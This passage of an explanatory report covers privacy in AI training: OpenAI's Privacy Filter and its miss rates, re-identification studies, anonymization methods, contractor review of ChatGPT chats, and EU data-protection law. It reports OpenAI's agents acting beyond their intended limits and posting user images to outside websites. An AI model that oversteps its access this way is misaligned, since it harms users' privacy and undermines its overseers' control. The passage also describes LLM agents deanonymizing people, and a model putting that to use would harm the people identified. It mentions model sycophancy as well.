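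A privacy guarantee is harder to give for text than for model updates, because you can't add a small random number to a sentence. One option is to keep private data away from the model that writes the text. Lin and colleagues do this in DP-ES, a method for improving an agent's instructions. It uses private records only to help score the new versions the model proposes, and it adds noise to the scores. FedSkillGit couldn't get the same guarantee by adding noise to its participants' scores, because its proposals come from private sessions.

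Keeping private sessions away from the writer would also make collective learning much less useful. The Dart lesson, for example, came from a single user's session. Developers could require several users to run into the same problem before a lesson becomes global. This would keep out many one-off personal details, but it would delay rare fixes and would not formally guarantee privacy on its own.

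## OpenAI's Privacy Filter and the removal of identifiers before training

A company can remove personal details from its users' text before an agent learns from it. Intercom does this before training Fin, and Scatter Lab failed to do it before training Iruda. A busy service collects too many conversations for people to clean by hand, so companies use software that finds identifiers and masks them, usually with placeholders. OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that does this, in April 2026.

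### From patterns to context

The simplest masking tools use pattern rules. A rule for email addresses, for example, matches an @ sign with a name before it and a domain after it. Such rules work well when the format is fixed. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 100% for email addresses, 95.5% for bank card numbers and 88% for Russian taxpayer numbers. F1 combines precision, the share of masked text that was an identifier, and recall, the share of identifiers that the tool masked.

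Names have no fixed format, so tools such as Presidio add a model that recognises the names of people and places. But not every name is private. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* (2025), a brochure that described the filter before its release, contrasts a famous scientist's biography with a private individual's contact details. A filter can tell the two apart only from the surrounding words.

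*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI built the filter to use this context. OpenAI started with a small language model that predicted the next token, then retrained it to label every token in a text using the words on both sides. The filter has 1.5 billion weights but uses only 50 million of them for each token. It can run on a laptop, so a pharmacy could mask Dana's message without first sending it to another company.

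### One sentence through the filter

The filter looks for eight categories of information: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, because a token can begin an identifier, continue it, end it, or be the whole of it. One more label marks text that needs no masking, for a total of 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels.

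Suppose the filter reads "Dana Whitlock moved to 14 Alder Row", and each word is one token:

| Token | Most probable label on its own | Label in the best sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | begins a name | begins a name |
| Whitlock | ends a name | ends a name |
| moved | no masking | no masking |
| to | no masking | no masking |
| 14 | begins an address | begins an address |
| Alder | is a whole name | continues an address |
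| Row | ends an address | ends an address |

Alder is also a surname, so the model might give it a 50% chance of being a name and a 45% chance of continuing an address. But an address can't begin at "14", stop for a person and end at "Row". A Viterbi decoder finds the highest-scoring sequence of labels that obeys such rules. If the address labels for "14" and "Row" have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the address reading scores 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.324. Alder can be a name only if "14" and "Row" are ordinary words. If each has a 5% chance of that, the name reading scores 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00125. The decoder picks the address, and the output is `[PRIVATE_PERSON] moved to [PRIVATE_ADDRESS]`.

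Six settings let a company control how readily the decoder starts, continues and ends a mask. For example, the Korean name Haneul also means "sky". If the model gives it a 30% chance of being a name, the decoder leaves it unmasked by default. Tripling the score for starting a mask raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, above the 0.7 for leaving the word alone, so the decoder masks it. This catches more people called Haneul, but it also masks the word in some sentences about the sky. The model card doesn't report how much these settings change recall or precision, so companies have to measure that on their own text.

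The filter masks too much even in the example OpenAI chose for its release statement. It correctly hides a sender's name, email address and phone number, but also a product's launch date, which identifies nobody.

But most of what Dana told the pharmacy would stay. The filter has no category for illnesses, jobs or family circumstances, so "epilepsy medicine" and "enough tablets for two more days" would go into the training set unchanged.

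### How many identifiers it misses

De Bourcy and colleagues tested the filter on three datasets. PII-Masking-300k contains synthetic text in six languages, CredData contains code with passwords and access keys, and SPY contains synthetic medical and legal questions. They calculated the scores by counting tokens.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
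| PII-Masking-300k, corrected labels | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| CredData | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2% |
| CredData, corrected labels | 75.0% | 96.5% | 84.4% |
| SPY | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% |
| SPY, after fine-tuning on 10% of its training data | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |

OpenAI corrected the labels in PII-Masking-300k because the filter often masked real identifiers that the dataset had failed to mark. GPT-5.4 reviewed these cases and flagged about 10,000 labels as missing. People checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. The team also tried reviewing cases where the dataset marked something that the filter had not masked, but people agreed with the model only 85% of the time, so the team left those labels unchanged. The corrections therefore mostly raised precision. They couldn't reveal identifiers that both the dataset and the filter had missed, so the true recall may be lower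 than measured.

The filter would leave roughly 39,000 of every million identifiers fully or partly unmasked. This estimate uses the average recall of about 96% in the model card's results by language, which seem to count whole identifiers. The recall of 98.04% is for tokens and would imply only 19,600 per million, but it probably doesn't hold for whole identifiers. On SPY, without fine-tuning, the filter would miss 205,000 per million.

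An independent evaluation by Uppala (2026), *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found more misses when it tested the released model on 32 benchmarks without fine-tuning. On English customer support messages, the closest match to the pharmacy's data, recall was 84.1%, so the filter would miss 159,000 of every million identifiers. Precision was 46.2%, so more than half of what the filter masked was not a labelled identifier. In financial documents, it found only 49% of the identifiers. The filter still had a higher F1 score than Presidio on all the English PII datasets, but GPT-4o did better than the filter on medical, legal and financial text.

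The filter depends heavily on how people write. De Bourcy and colleagues generated short test sentences, some of them deliberately awkward:

| How the identifier appeared | Recall |
|---|---|
| After a clue ("This is my home landline number: …") | 86.3% |
| Before the clue ("… is my home landline number") | 70.5% |
| With no clue | 58.4% |
| With a misleading description, such as a cheese-ageing batch code | 68.7% |
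| With digits written as words | 67.4% |
| With extra spaces | 63.1% |
| Split across lines | 81.2% |
| With "[at]" or "[dot]" in an email or web address | 97.6% |

Addresses were the hardest category. The filter caught only 41.4% of them, even when a clue came just before the address. It also did poorly when a user said early in a conversation that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. The team suspects that the filter's training data contained too few such cases. The design may also set a limit. Each of the filter's eight layers covers at most 128 tokens in either direction, so a clue more than 1,024 tokens away may be unable to affect a label.

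Results outside English vary with the test. In OpenAI's synthetic tests of 13 more languages, recall ranged from 80.1% for Hausa to 93.1% for Portuguese. Uppala found F1 scores below 4% for names in Farsi and Ukrainian, but on a benchmark of encyclopedic text where the English score was only 39.7%. Many names in that text probably belong to public figures whom the filter is supposed to leave alone.

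According to the model card, the filter may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, initials and unusual types of credentials. The errors therefore affect some users more than others. A name that was rare in the training data is more likely to stay in the text, and a rare name is also easier to trace. OpenAI warns that the filter guarantees neither anonymity nor legal compliance, and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text. The SPY results show that fine-tuning helps a lot, but a company first needs people to label examples from its own data.

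### Identifying people from what remains

Recall counts every missed identifier equally, although a missed phone number is far worse than a missed gender. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of re-identification instead. They used US census records to generate texts about realistic people, ran 12 masking and rewriting tools on the texts, and had a language model guess personal details from the output. A person counts as re-identified if the model recovers a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or a combination of traits that fewer than five people are likely to share. Across the tools, the average re-identification rate was 44% when the texts gave identifiers in standard form and 69% when the forms were unusual.

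*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (Chew, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Malaysian data and included OpenAI's filter. In Malaysian English, the attacker re-identified 18% of people after filtering when identifiers had a standard form and 59% when they didn't. In Malay, the rates were 42% and 83%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was prompted to mask identifying details instead, the rates were 21% and 24% in English and 20% and 37% in Malay. When texts contained only indirect hints, the attacker re-identified 35% of people from the original text and 18% after filtering. Both studies chose people with unusual combinations of traits, so the rates are higher than they would be for average users.

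An agent with web search can go further and find a person's name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, usernames and links, and gave the result to an agent. It correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. These users weren't hiding their identities, so people who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to find.

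Researchers have also re-identified people in interviews that a company had redacted for publication. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI in December 2025. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI agents to link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific publications. Lermen and colleagues later matched 9 of 33. Both had picked interviews in which scientists discussed their research, which often leads to a published paper. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews and found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4%. Nobody has confirmed these matches with the participants.

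Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that they could test defences on cases where they knew the correct identities. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people, averaging between 41 seconds and a little over four minutes per interview. Some models identified 15% to 28% without searching, using what they had learned in training.

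The researchers then used Presidio to mask 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. At least one model still identified 85.3% of these people. The interviews already contained no personal names, and Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. Ordinary wording still revealed who people were, such as a job description together with a project and the years it lasted.

Dana is harder to find this way because a short message about a late parcel contains little that can be matched to public web pages, though a neighbour might still recognise her. These attacks also need the text itself. A reviewer of the masked training set can read it, but someone querying the trained model would first have to extract it.

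### Rewriting and generalizing

A language model can rewrite a text to make these details less specific. "Epilepsy medicine" could become "a long-term medicine", and "Milbrook" could become "a small town". *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. It measured how useful the text remained by checking how many facts about a participant's background another model could still recover, paired with what the participant said. The table shows how many people an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini identified. Of the three attackers tested, this agent identified the most people for every method except random replacement.

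| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions on what to preserve | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, with minimal instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting until a model can't infer eight personal traits | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 140 per token | 10 | 59.3% |
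| Random word replacement, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA, the researchers' own method, first uses an agent with web search to look for details that could identify the person, beyond a standard list of eight traits. A model then marks the passages that reveal them, writes several replacements, and keeps the version that leaks least. Most of the privacy gain comes from the added details. With only the eight standard traits and the same underlying model, AURA protected people about as well as repeated rewriting did and kept 6.4 percentage points more information.

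The search step also puts privacy at risk because the agent looks up details from the unprotected text. AURA needs many calls to a large model for each interview, while OpenAI's filter labels a text in one pass. AURA also gives no formal guarantee, so a better attacker might identify more people. Random word replacement has a formal guarantee, but a limit of 140 for each token is too loose to guarantee much, and the strict version destroyed the text.

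### Substitutes and synthetic text

Another option is to replace real details with plausible false ones. Wen and Li did this with details that identified their interviewees, changing 0.85% of the characters in the text. The average share of people that a model identified fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. Masking with Presidio reduced it only to 62.0%, while deleting passages that a specially trained model had marked as risky reduced it to 35.1%. Some attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, dismissed them as transcription errors and still found the right person. False details may also lead an attacker to accuse someone else.

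Invented substitutes have an advantage over placeholders for training. Furukawa and Oprea's model learned to write placeholders where users needed real names. A model trained on substitutes such as "Orla Fennimore, 9 Mill Lane" would have no reason to do that. Substitutes also make missed identifiers harder to spot. If "14 Alder Row" survives in a text full of placeholders, it is obviously real, but a reader can't easily tell it from thousands of invented addresses. The software has to use the same substitute for each identifier throughout a conversation, or the agent will seem to send a parcel to the wrong person.

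False names do little harm to what the agent learns, but changing other facts can mislead it. If the software changed Dana's medicine to a different drug, the agent might learn the wrong advice about missed doses. Generalizing causes a milder problem, because it can remove details the agent needs. The pharmacy's rule for urgent parcels depends on how many days' supply the customer has left, and the agent couldn't learn that rule from "some tablets left".

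A company could also train on fully synthetic conversations, as Google does for Gboard's proofreading feature. But if a model writes these conversations by paraphrasing real ones, they can keep the combinations of details that identified people in the masked interviews. Wen and Li found that models still identified 45.9% of people on average after masking and paraphrasing.

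## How ChatGPT conversations reached reviewers and public websites

OpenAI runs a version of Privacy Filter on the ChatGPT conversations it uses for training, but other people can still see those conversations after filtering. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that hundreds of contractors were reading them to rate ChatGPT's answers, and eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted users' images on outside websites.

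### From the chat window to the training data

Suppose Dana asks ChatGPT what to do about her late medicine and attaches a photo of an earlier box. OpenAI may train on what she types and uploads unless she turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business and enterprise accounts, or from the accounts of developers who connect their own software to its models, unless an administrator has opted in.

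*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI first removes the account details from the data, then uses the filter to take out names, contact details and account numbers. After the first step, someone who opens the training file can't look up whose conversation it is. The second step, which deals with what Dana wrote about herself, is less reliable. The mention of her epilepsy would probably stay in the text, since the released version of the filter doesn't mask illnesses.

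A developer can then use the cleaned conversation for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. People may also read it and rate the answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly.

### What opting out changes

If Dana turns the setting off, OpenAI stops using her new conversations for training. Her earlier ones may already be in a training set, and a model may have learned from them. OpenAI can't easily find those copies, because it has removed the account details it would need to search by. It could search for the text itself, but the filter has removed the most distinctive words. Scatter Lab would have had the same difficulty with Iruda's reply database.

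Deleting the conversation doesn't solve this either. Under the retention rules OpenAI published in 2025, the company removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account, as it does with the training copy.

Even after Dana opts out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if she rates an answer in it with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Staff and contractors may also read her chats to investigate abuse or give support, since opting out covers only training.

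### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked internal documents and real users' prompts to describe how contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. The contractors can see whole conversations, but not usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information beforehand, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

Reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they may live. It may help reviewers judge the quality of a personalised answer. It also brings together details that the user mentioned in separate conversations.

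In her question about a late parcel, Dana might mention only that she has epilepsy and has just moved. Suppose the summary also includes her town, Milbrook, which has 8,000 people. About 1% of people have epilepsy, so about 80 people in Milbrook would have it. If a tenth of them move house each year, fewer than one moves in a typical month. A reviewer who knew the town could probably work out who Dana was, although neither text contains her name. Few reviewers will know any particular user's town, but a reviewer with web search could look for other clues.

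The number of missed identifiers that contractors see depends on how much they read, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose 300 contractors each read 50 conversations a day, and a third of those conversations contain one identifier. If the filter misses 4% of the identifiers, as in OpenAI's own tests, the contractors would see about 200 a day. If it misses 16%, as in Uppala's test on customer support messages, they would see about 800. OpenAI's internal version of the filter may miss fewer than the released one.

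This kind of review probably leaves less of a conversation in the model than direct fine-tuning does. Developers commonly use ratings to train a reward model, and Pappu and colleagues found far less memorization with that method. But a contractor has to read the conversation to rate it, and differential privacy in training wouldn't prevent that, because the contractor reads the text before the model learns from the rating.

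404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. The company says publicly that a limited number of staff and contractors may read content to improve its models, but someone using the chat window would have to look for that information. A person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

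Hiding usernames from reviewers may not free OpenAI from its legal duty to inform people. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court that this duty applies when an organisation collects data, whether or not a later recipient can identify anyone. By that reasoning, OpenAI would have to tell European users about the reviewers even if no reviewer could recognise them, though whether a help page is enough is a separate question.

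### The 53 images

On 25 September, OpenAI updated its public page about incidents involving its agents to include the posting of users' images. Agents in its training and testing systems had acted outside their intended limits and sent data to other websites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company had found 53 instances of users' images on image-hosting sites. Most news reports describe these as 53 images. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), it is unclear whether 53 is the number of images or the number of users, who might each have uploaded several.

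OpenAI said that this was "not an appropriate use of this data". It declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated. It also declined to say when the agents had posted them, except that it was before it added new safeguards following another agent incident in July. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that the company didn't name the hosting sites either. The French news agency AFP asked whether sensitive information might have leaked and received no immediate reply.

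These gaps make the harm hard to judge, because 53 photos of rashes, passports or children would be a much more serious leak than 53 AI-generated landscapes. The links were not publicly listed, so people would normally need an image's address to open it. That limits the likely audience, but anyone who obtains the address can open the image.

By late September, the hosting companies had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest taken down. Taking an image down doesn't delete any copies people have already saved.

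OpenAI said it couldn't link the images to accounts because it had removed the account details before training. It therefore had no direct way to notify the people affected. If Dana wanted to know whether her photo was among the 53, OpenAI couldn't look up her account to check, so she would have to describe the photo or send it again for comparison. A neighbour who saw the photo might still recognise her from a face or from the label on the medicine box.

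The filter may be little help with such a photo, because the version OpenAI released in April only labels words in text. OpenAI may have combined its internal version with software that reads or blurs images, but its description mentions only names, contact details and account numbers. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story, cites three people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that personal information may survive the cleaning and leak while a model is working.

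Mills calls this the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data. The Brussels Times wrongly calls it the first known security incident at the company to affect user data. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. More cases like the images may emerge, because OpenAI expects its review of the agents' activity logs to take months.

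### Why nobody had to extract the images

Most of the attacks on trained models described earlier have to extract private text from the weights, which may have retained only fragments. The 53 images, however, were still ordinary files. Oreskovic reports that the agents apparently got them from OpenAI's own training data. The leak therefore didn't depend on a model having memorized the images, and a test for memorization would not have detected it.

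An agent that learns to answer questions about photos has to receive photos, so its access to a user's image isn't necessarily a mistake. But the image can leak if the agent can also send files out. Either kind of access may be harmless alone. An agent can't leak Dana's private photo if it has web access but sees only public photos, or if it sees her photo but has no outside connection.

A privacy guarantee for the finished model would not have prevented the leak, because differential privacy limits what people can learn from the weights, while the images sit unprotected in storage until training uses them. Google's newer system for Gboard protects data at this stage by encrypting the typed text and releasing the key only to a program that outsiders can inspect. This is harder to do for an agent, because its actions vary between tasks and nobody can read them in advance.

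A developer could instead separate tasks that use private data from tasks that need the web. The software around the agent should enforce this separation, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Arceo and Narsing's tests of access checks at Red Hat support this approach, although they concerned document searches, not training systems. To give the agent practice at using photos and the web together, the developer could use photos taken for that purpose by people who had agreed to their publication. These photos might be less varied than users' uploads, and the agent would learn somewhat less from them.

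Developers can also keep less data. If OpenAI deleted each image once it was no longer needed for training, fewer images could leak at any time. But researchers often reuse data to compare one model with the next, and investigators may need it to work out what leaked.

Business customers were better protected in this case because OpenAI trains on their data only with an administrator's permission. But this rule protects them only from leaks in the training system. Conrad Stosz, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation Transluce, told Mills that an agent working for a company could plausibly take an action that reveals sensitive information it had access to.

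### Settings at other companies

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 and asked users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. The switch allowing this was on by default on the screen that announced the change. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. Turning the switch off keeps the data out of new training, but doesn't affect training already under way or models already trained on the data. The terms for business customers exclude their data from this arrangement. Constantin reports that Anthropic has human reviewers look only at data from users who allow training, and removes account identifiers first.

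Google tells users of Gemini, its chatbot, that people review some saved chats. Under its 2025 privacy notice, it separates these chats from the user's account and may keep them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. If the user turns off activity saving, Google still keeps new chats for up to 72 hours. For Workspace, its office software for organisations, Google promises not to train generative models on customers' data without permission.

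Meta gives many users less choice. In 2025 it trained on people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. Users in the European Union could object through a form, but US users had no equivalent. Meta did not train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shared them with the assistant. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors reviewing Meta AI chats had seen names, phone numbers and selfies.

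Users of the coding tool Cursor can turn on Privacy Mode to keep their prompts and code out of training. Programmers' prompts may contain fewer intimate details than Dana's, but their files can hold passwords or a client's customer records.

These settings work differently at each company. Turning off training at Anthropic also greatly shortens how long the company keeps the data, while at OpenAI the conversation stays in the user's history. At Google, deleting a reviewed chat doesn't delete the reviewer's copy. A user who knows only whether training is on can't tell how long a company will keep a conversation or who may read it.

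### The dispute over consent

Developers have a good reason to learn from real conversations. The documents Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less ready to flatter and agree) and to stop presenting itself as a person. Several lawsuits allege that the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides. Staff can write test conversations to look for this behaviour, but they may not anticipate how it develops over weeks with someone who is lonely or ill. Real conversations of that kind help developers find the problem, but they are also among those people would least want a stranger to read.

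OpenAI relies on its terms to show that users have consented. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in an earlier privacy suit, the company argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms and a privacy policy under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". Similar wording could cover both a company that stores data for OpenAI and a contractor who reads a conversation about someone's marriage, although most users would probably consider them very different. Korea's data protection commission rejected a similarly broad phrase in the Iruda case, though under a different law.

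News reports of the 53 images show the same disagreement. The Brussels Times says the users agreed to training, while Mills says they had not opted out. Both descriptions fit because the training setting is on by default, but Mills's is more precise, since some of these users may never have seen the setting.

Human review doesn't seem to require including every user by default. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If one in a thousand volunteered, the 300 contractors in the earlier example would need 60 days to read a single conversation from each of those 900,000 people. Users donated all of the more than one million messages in Zaman and Garimella's collection. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people in a crisis might be especially unlikely to sign up, so OpenAI could miss some of the failures it most needs to find. Asking users for permission after a conversation, when they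 can see what they would be sharing, might reduce this problem. Training needs far more data than human review, and volunteers might not supply enough.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users allege in a court complaint that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were. They want to sue on behalf of a larger group, alleging that outside companies reviewed conversations without users' consent.

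A second proposed class action, filed in California on 13 October 2026, concerns children. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that a parent is suing on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI collected health information, family details, photos and voice recordings from children and trained on their data. According to the complaint, a child can open an account just by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". The plaintiffs argue that California law makes OpenAI's terms void for minors. If a court agrees, OpenAI couldn't rely on those terms as the children's consent. The plaintiffs want restitution and a share in the company. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

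An AI agent connected to a user's email or messaging service can read what other people have written to that user. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had intended to train models on private messages obtained this way, but had now committed not to (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). The Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the EU, considers such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and a breach of EU data protection law. Its statement names no companies and doesn't mention Project Lily or the images.

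The commitments cover messages that an agent reads through a connected account. If Dana's sister writes to her about a miscarriage and Dana pastes the message into ChatGPT to ask how to reply, the message becomes part of Dana's prompt. Dana's setting then determines whether OpenAI may train on it, and her sister may never know that Dana pasted it.

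## European data protection law and the right to have learned data erased

Ireland's regulator was dealing with private messages that companies had not yet trained on. Once a model has learned from somebody's data, regulators and courts also have to decide whether the model's weights contain personal data and whether the person can have that data erased.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who is identified or identifiable. National regulators enforce it, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates their work. In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the board how the GDPR applies to AI models trained on personal data. The board replied in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which guides regulators but doesn't bind courts.

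### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, the company running it needs no legal ground to keep it and has nothing in it to erase. But the EDPB doesn't let companies assume this about a model trained on personal data, because such data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

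1. Someone with direct access to the model extracts that person's data from it.
2. Someone gets the data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

To decide whether a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from it, given the method's cost, the time it takes and the available technology. The test is strict because it applies to each person. If an attacker can recover one customer's phone number from a model trained on 50,000 customers' chats, the model isn't anonymous, even though the extraction rate is only 0.002%.

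The company has to support its claim with evidence. Regulators can examine how it chose and cleaned the data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, and which attacks it tested the model against. A filter on the model's answers reduces the second risk but not the first. Tests show resistance only to the attacks they covered, and a model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use. If the company's records don't show effective measures, regulators can find that it broke the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted any data.

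Suppose Dana's pharmacy operates in the EU. It masks names in its customers' chats, fine-tunes its agent on the masked chats, and keeps one memory for all customers. The memory clearly contains personal data, because it stores Dana's diagnosis and new address as plain text. It is less clear whether the weights do, but masking tools miss identifiers, and experiments have recovered email addresses from fine-tuned models by asking them about a named person. The pharmacy would therefore probably have to treat the weights as personal data too. It would have a better case for not doing so if it had trained the model with a strict differential privacy guarantee for each customer.

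### Whether weights contain personal data

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the opposite view in a discussion paper of July 2024. The commissioner argues that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, none of which identifies anyone. A model may produce a true statement about a person by combining common patterns, so the statement doesn't prove that the weights contained it. The commissioner also argues that extraction attacks may take too much effort to count as reasonably likely. On this view, Dana could object to the model's output about her and have her chats deleted, but she would have no right to have anything erased from the weights.

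According to the EDPB, information can relate to a person regardless of how it is stored, even if it is encoded so that only software can read it. It can also relate to a person when it is wrong, since a model may infer something false about someone.

Planted test facts support the board on this point. If a model trained on Orla Fennimore's invented nine-digit code can repeat it, general patterns of language can't explain the result, and it matters little that no single weight contains the code. The Hamburg argument is more convincing for details that the model has never been shown to reproduce. In the Munich hospital experiments, a model that had never seen the discharge summaries also produced many of the patients' names, so producing a name doesn't prove that a model learned it from the summaries. A case-by-case test fits this mixed evidence but leaves companies unsure of their legal position.

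### Training without asking for consent

A company needs a legal ground to train on personal data. Consent is one, but many companies prefer to rely on their "legitimate interests", which lets them start without asking. The EDPB describes a test with three steps, all of which the company has to pass:

1. **Interest.** The company's aim must be lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing an agent that assists users can qualify. Keeping every chat in case it is useful one day would be too speculative.
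2. **Necessity.** There must be no less intrusive way to achieve the aim equally well. The pharmacy's agent has to learn how to redirect a parcel, but it doesn't need Dana's name or street for that. If synthetic chats would teach it just as well, the pharmacy can't use real ones on this ground.
3. **Balance.** People's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's aim. This depends on how sensitive the data is, what could happen to people, and whether they could reasonably expect the use.

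A sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to create that expectation. The board also distinguishes between using someone's data to adapt the service to them and using it to change the service for all customers. Dana might expect the agent to remember her new address the next time she orders, but not to store it in a memory that supplies examples for strangers' sessions. The board cites a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's large-scale use of people's data, particularly children's.

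If people's interests outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards. The board's examples include replacing names with invented ones, waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. Safeguards that the GDPR already requires don't count.

The GDPR gives health data special protection, so the pharmacy can't rely on legitimate interests alone to use it. It also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. In October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in *Lindenapotheke* that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. The pharmacy would therefore need an exception for most of its chats about orders, including those that never mention an illness.

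### When the training was unlawful

If a company trains a model without a valid legal ground, regulators can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the data. When erasing part of the dataset isn't possible, they can order the company to erase all of it, or even the model itself, if that is proportionate. They may accept retraining instead. Whether anyone can lawfully go on using the model depends on what it retains:

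| Does the model retain personal data? | Who uses it later? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company that trained it | Regulators decide case by case, and the violation can count against later use |
| Yes | Another company | The new user has to check how the developer got the data, and whether a regulator or court has found a violation |
| No | Either | The violation doesn't make it unlawful to run the model |

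The second row matters to any business that builds an agent on somebody else's model. The pharmacy couldn't claim it didn't know about the problem if a regulator had publicly ruled against the developer. The third row gives developers a strong reason to make their models anonymous, but it also lets a company keep the commercial benefit of data it had no right to use, although regulators could still punish the company for the training itself.

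In the best-known European case, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. The fine was partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal ground, and partly for not reporting the March 2023 bug that exposed users' chat titles. The regulator also told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign, but it didn't order the company to delete a model. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

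### The 2025 ruling on pseudonymized data

A company might try to avoid these rules by removing account details before it passes chats to the firm that trains its agent. The Court of Justice ruled on a similar arrangement in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the commenters it would.

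According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expresses it, so a regulator needn't analyse its content to decide whether it relates to that person. The court also held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone. If a recipient really can't identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient, although it still is for the organisation that holds the key. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR uses the same definitions, according to *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts.

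The training firm could therefore argue that the coded chats are not personal data in its hands. This argument is more plausible for a table of delivery times than for conversations. Lermen and colleagues' agents identified people from their posts for a few dollars each, which makes it harder to argue that a recipient can't reasonably do the same. The ruling might also apply to weights, although the court didn't consider AI models. If it does, the same model could contain personal data for a company that still has the training set to compare it with, but not for a customer who can only ask it questions.

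### Proposed changes to the GDPR

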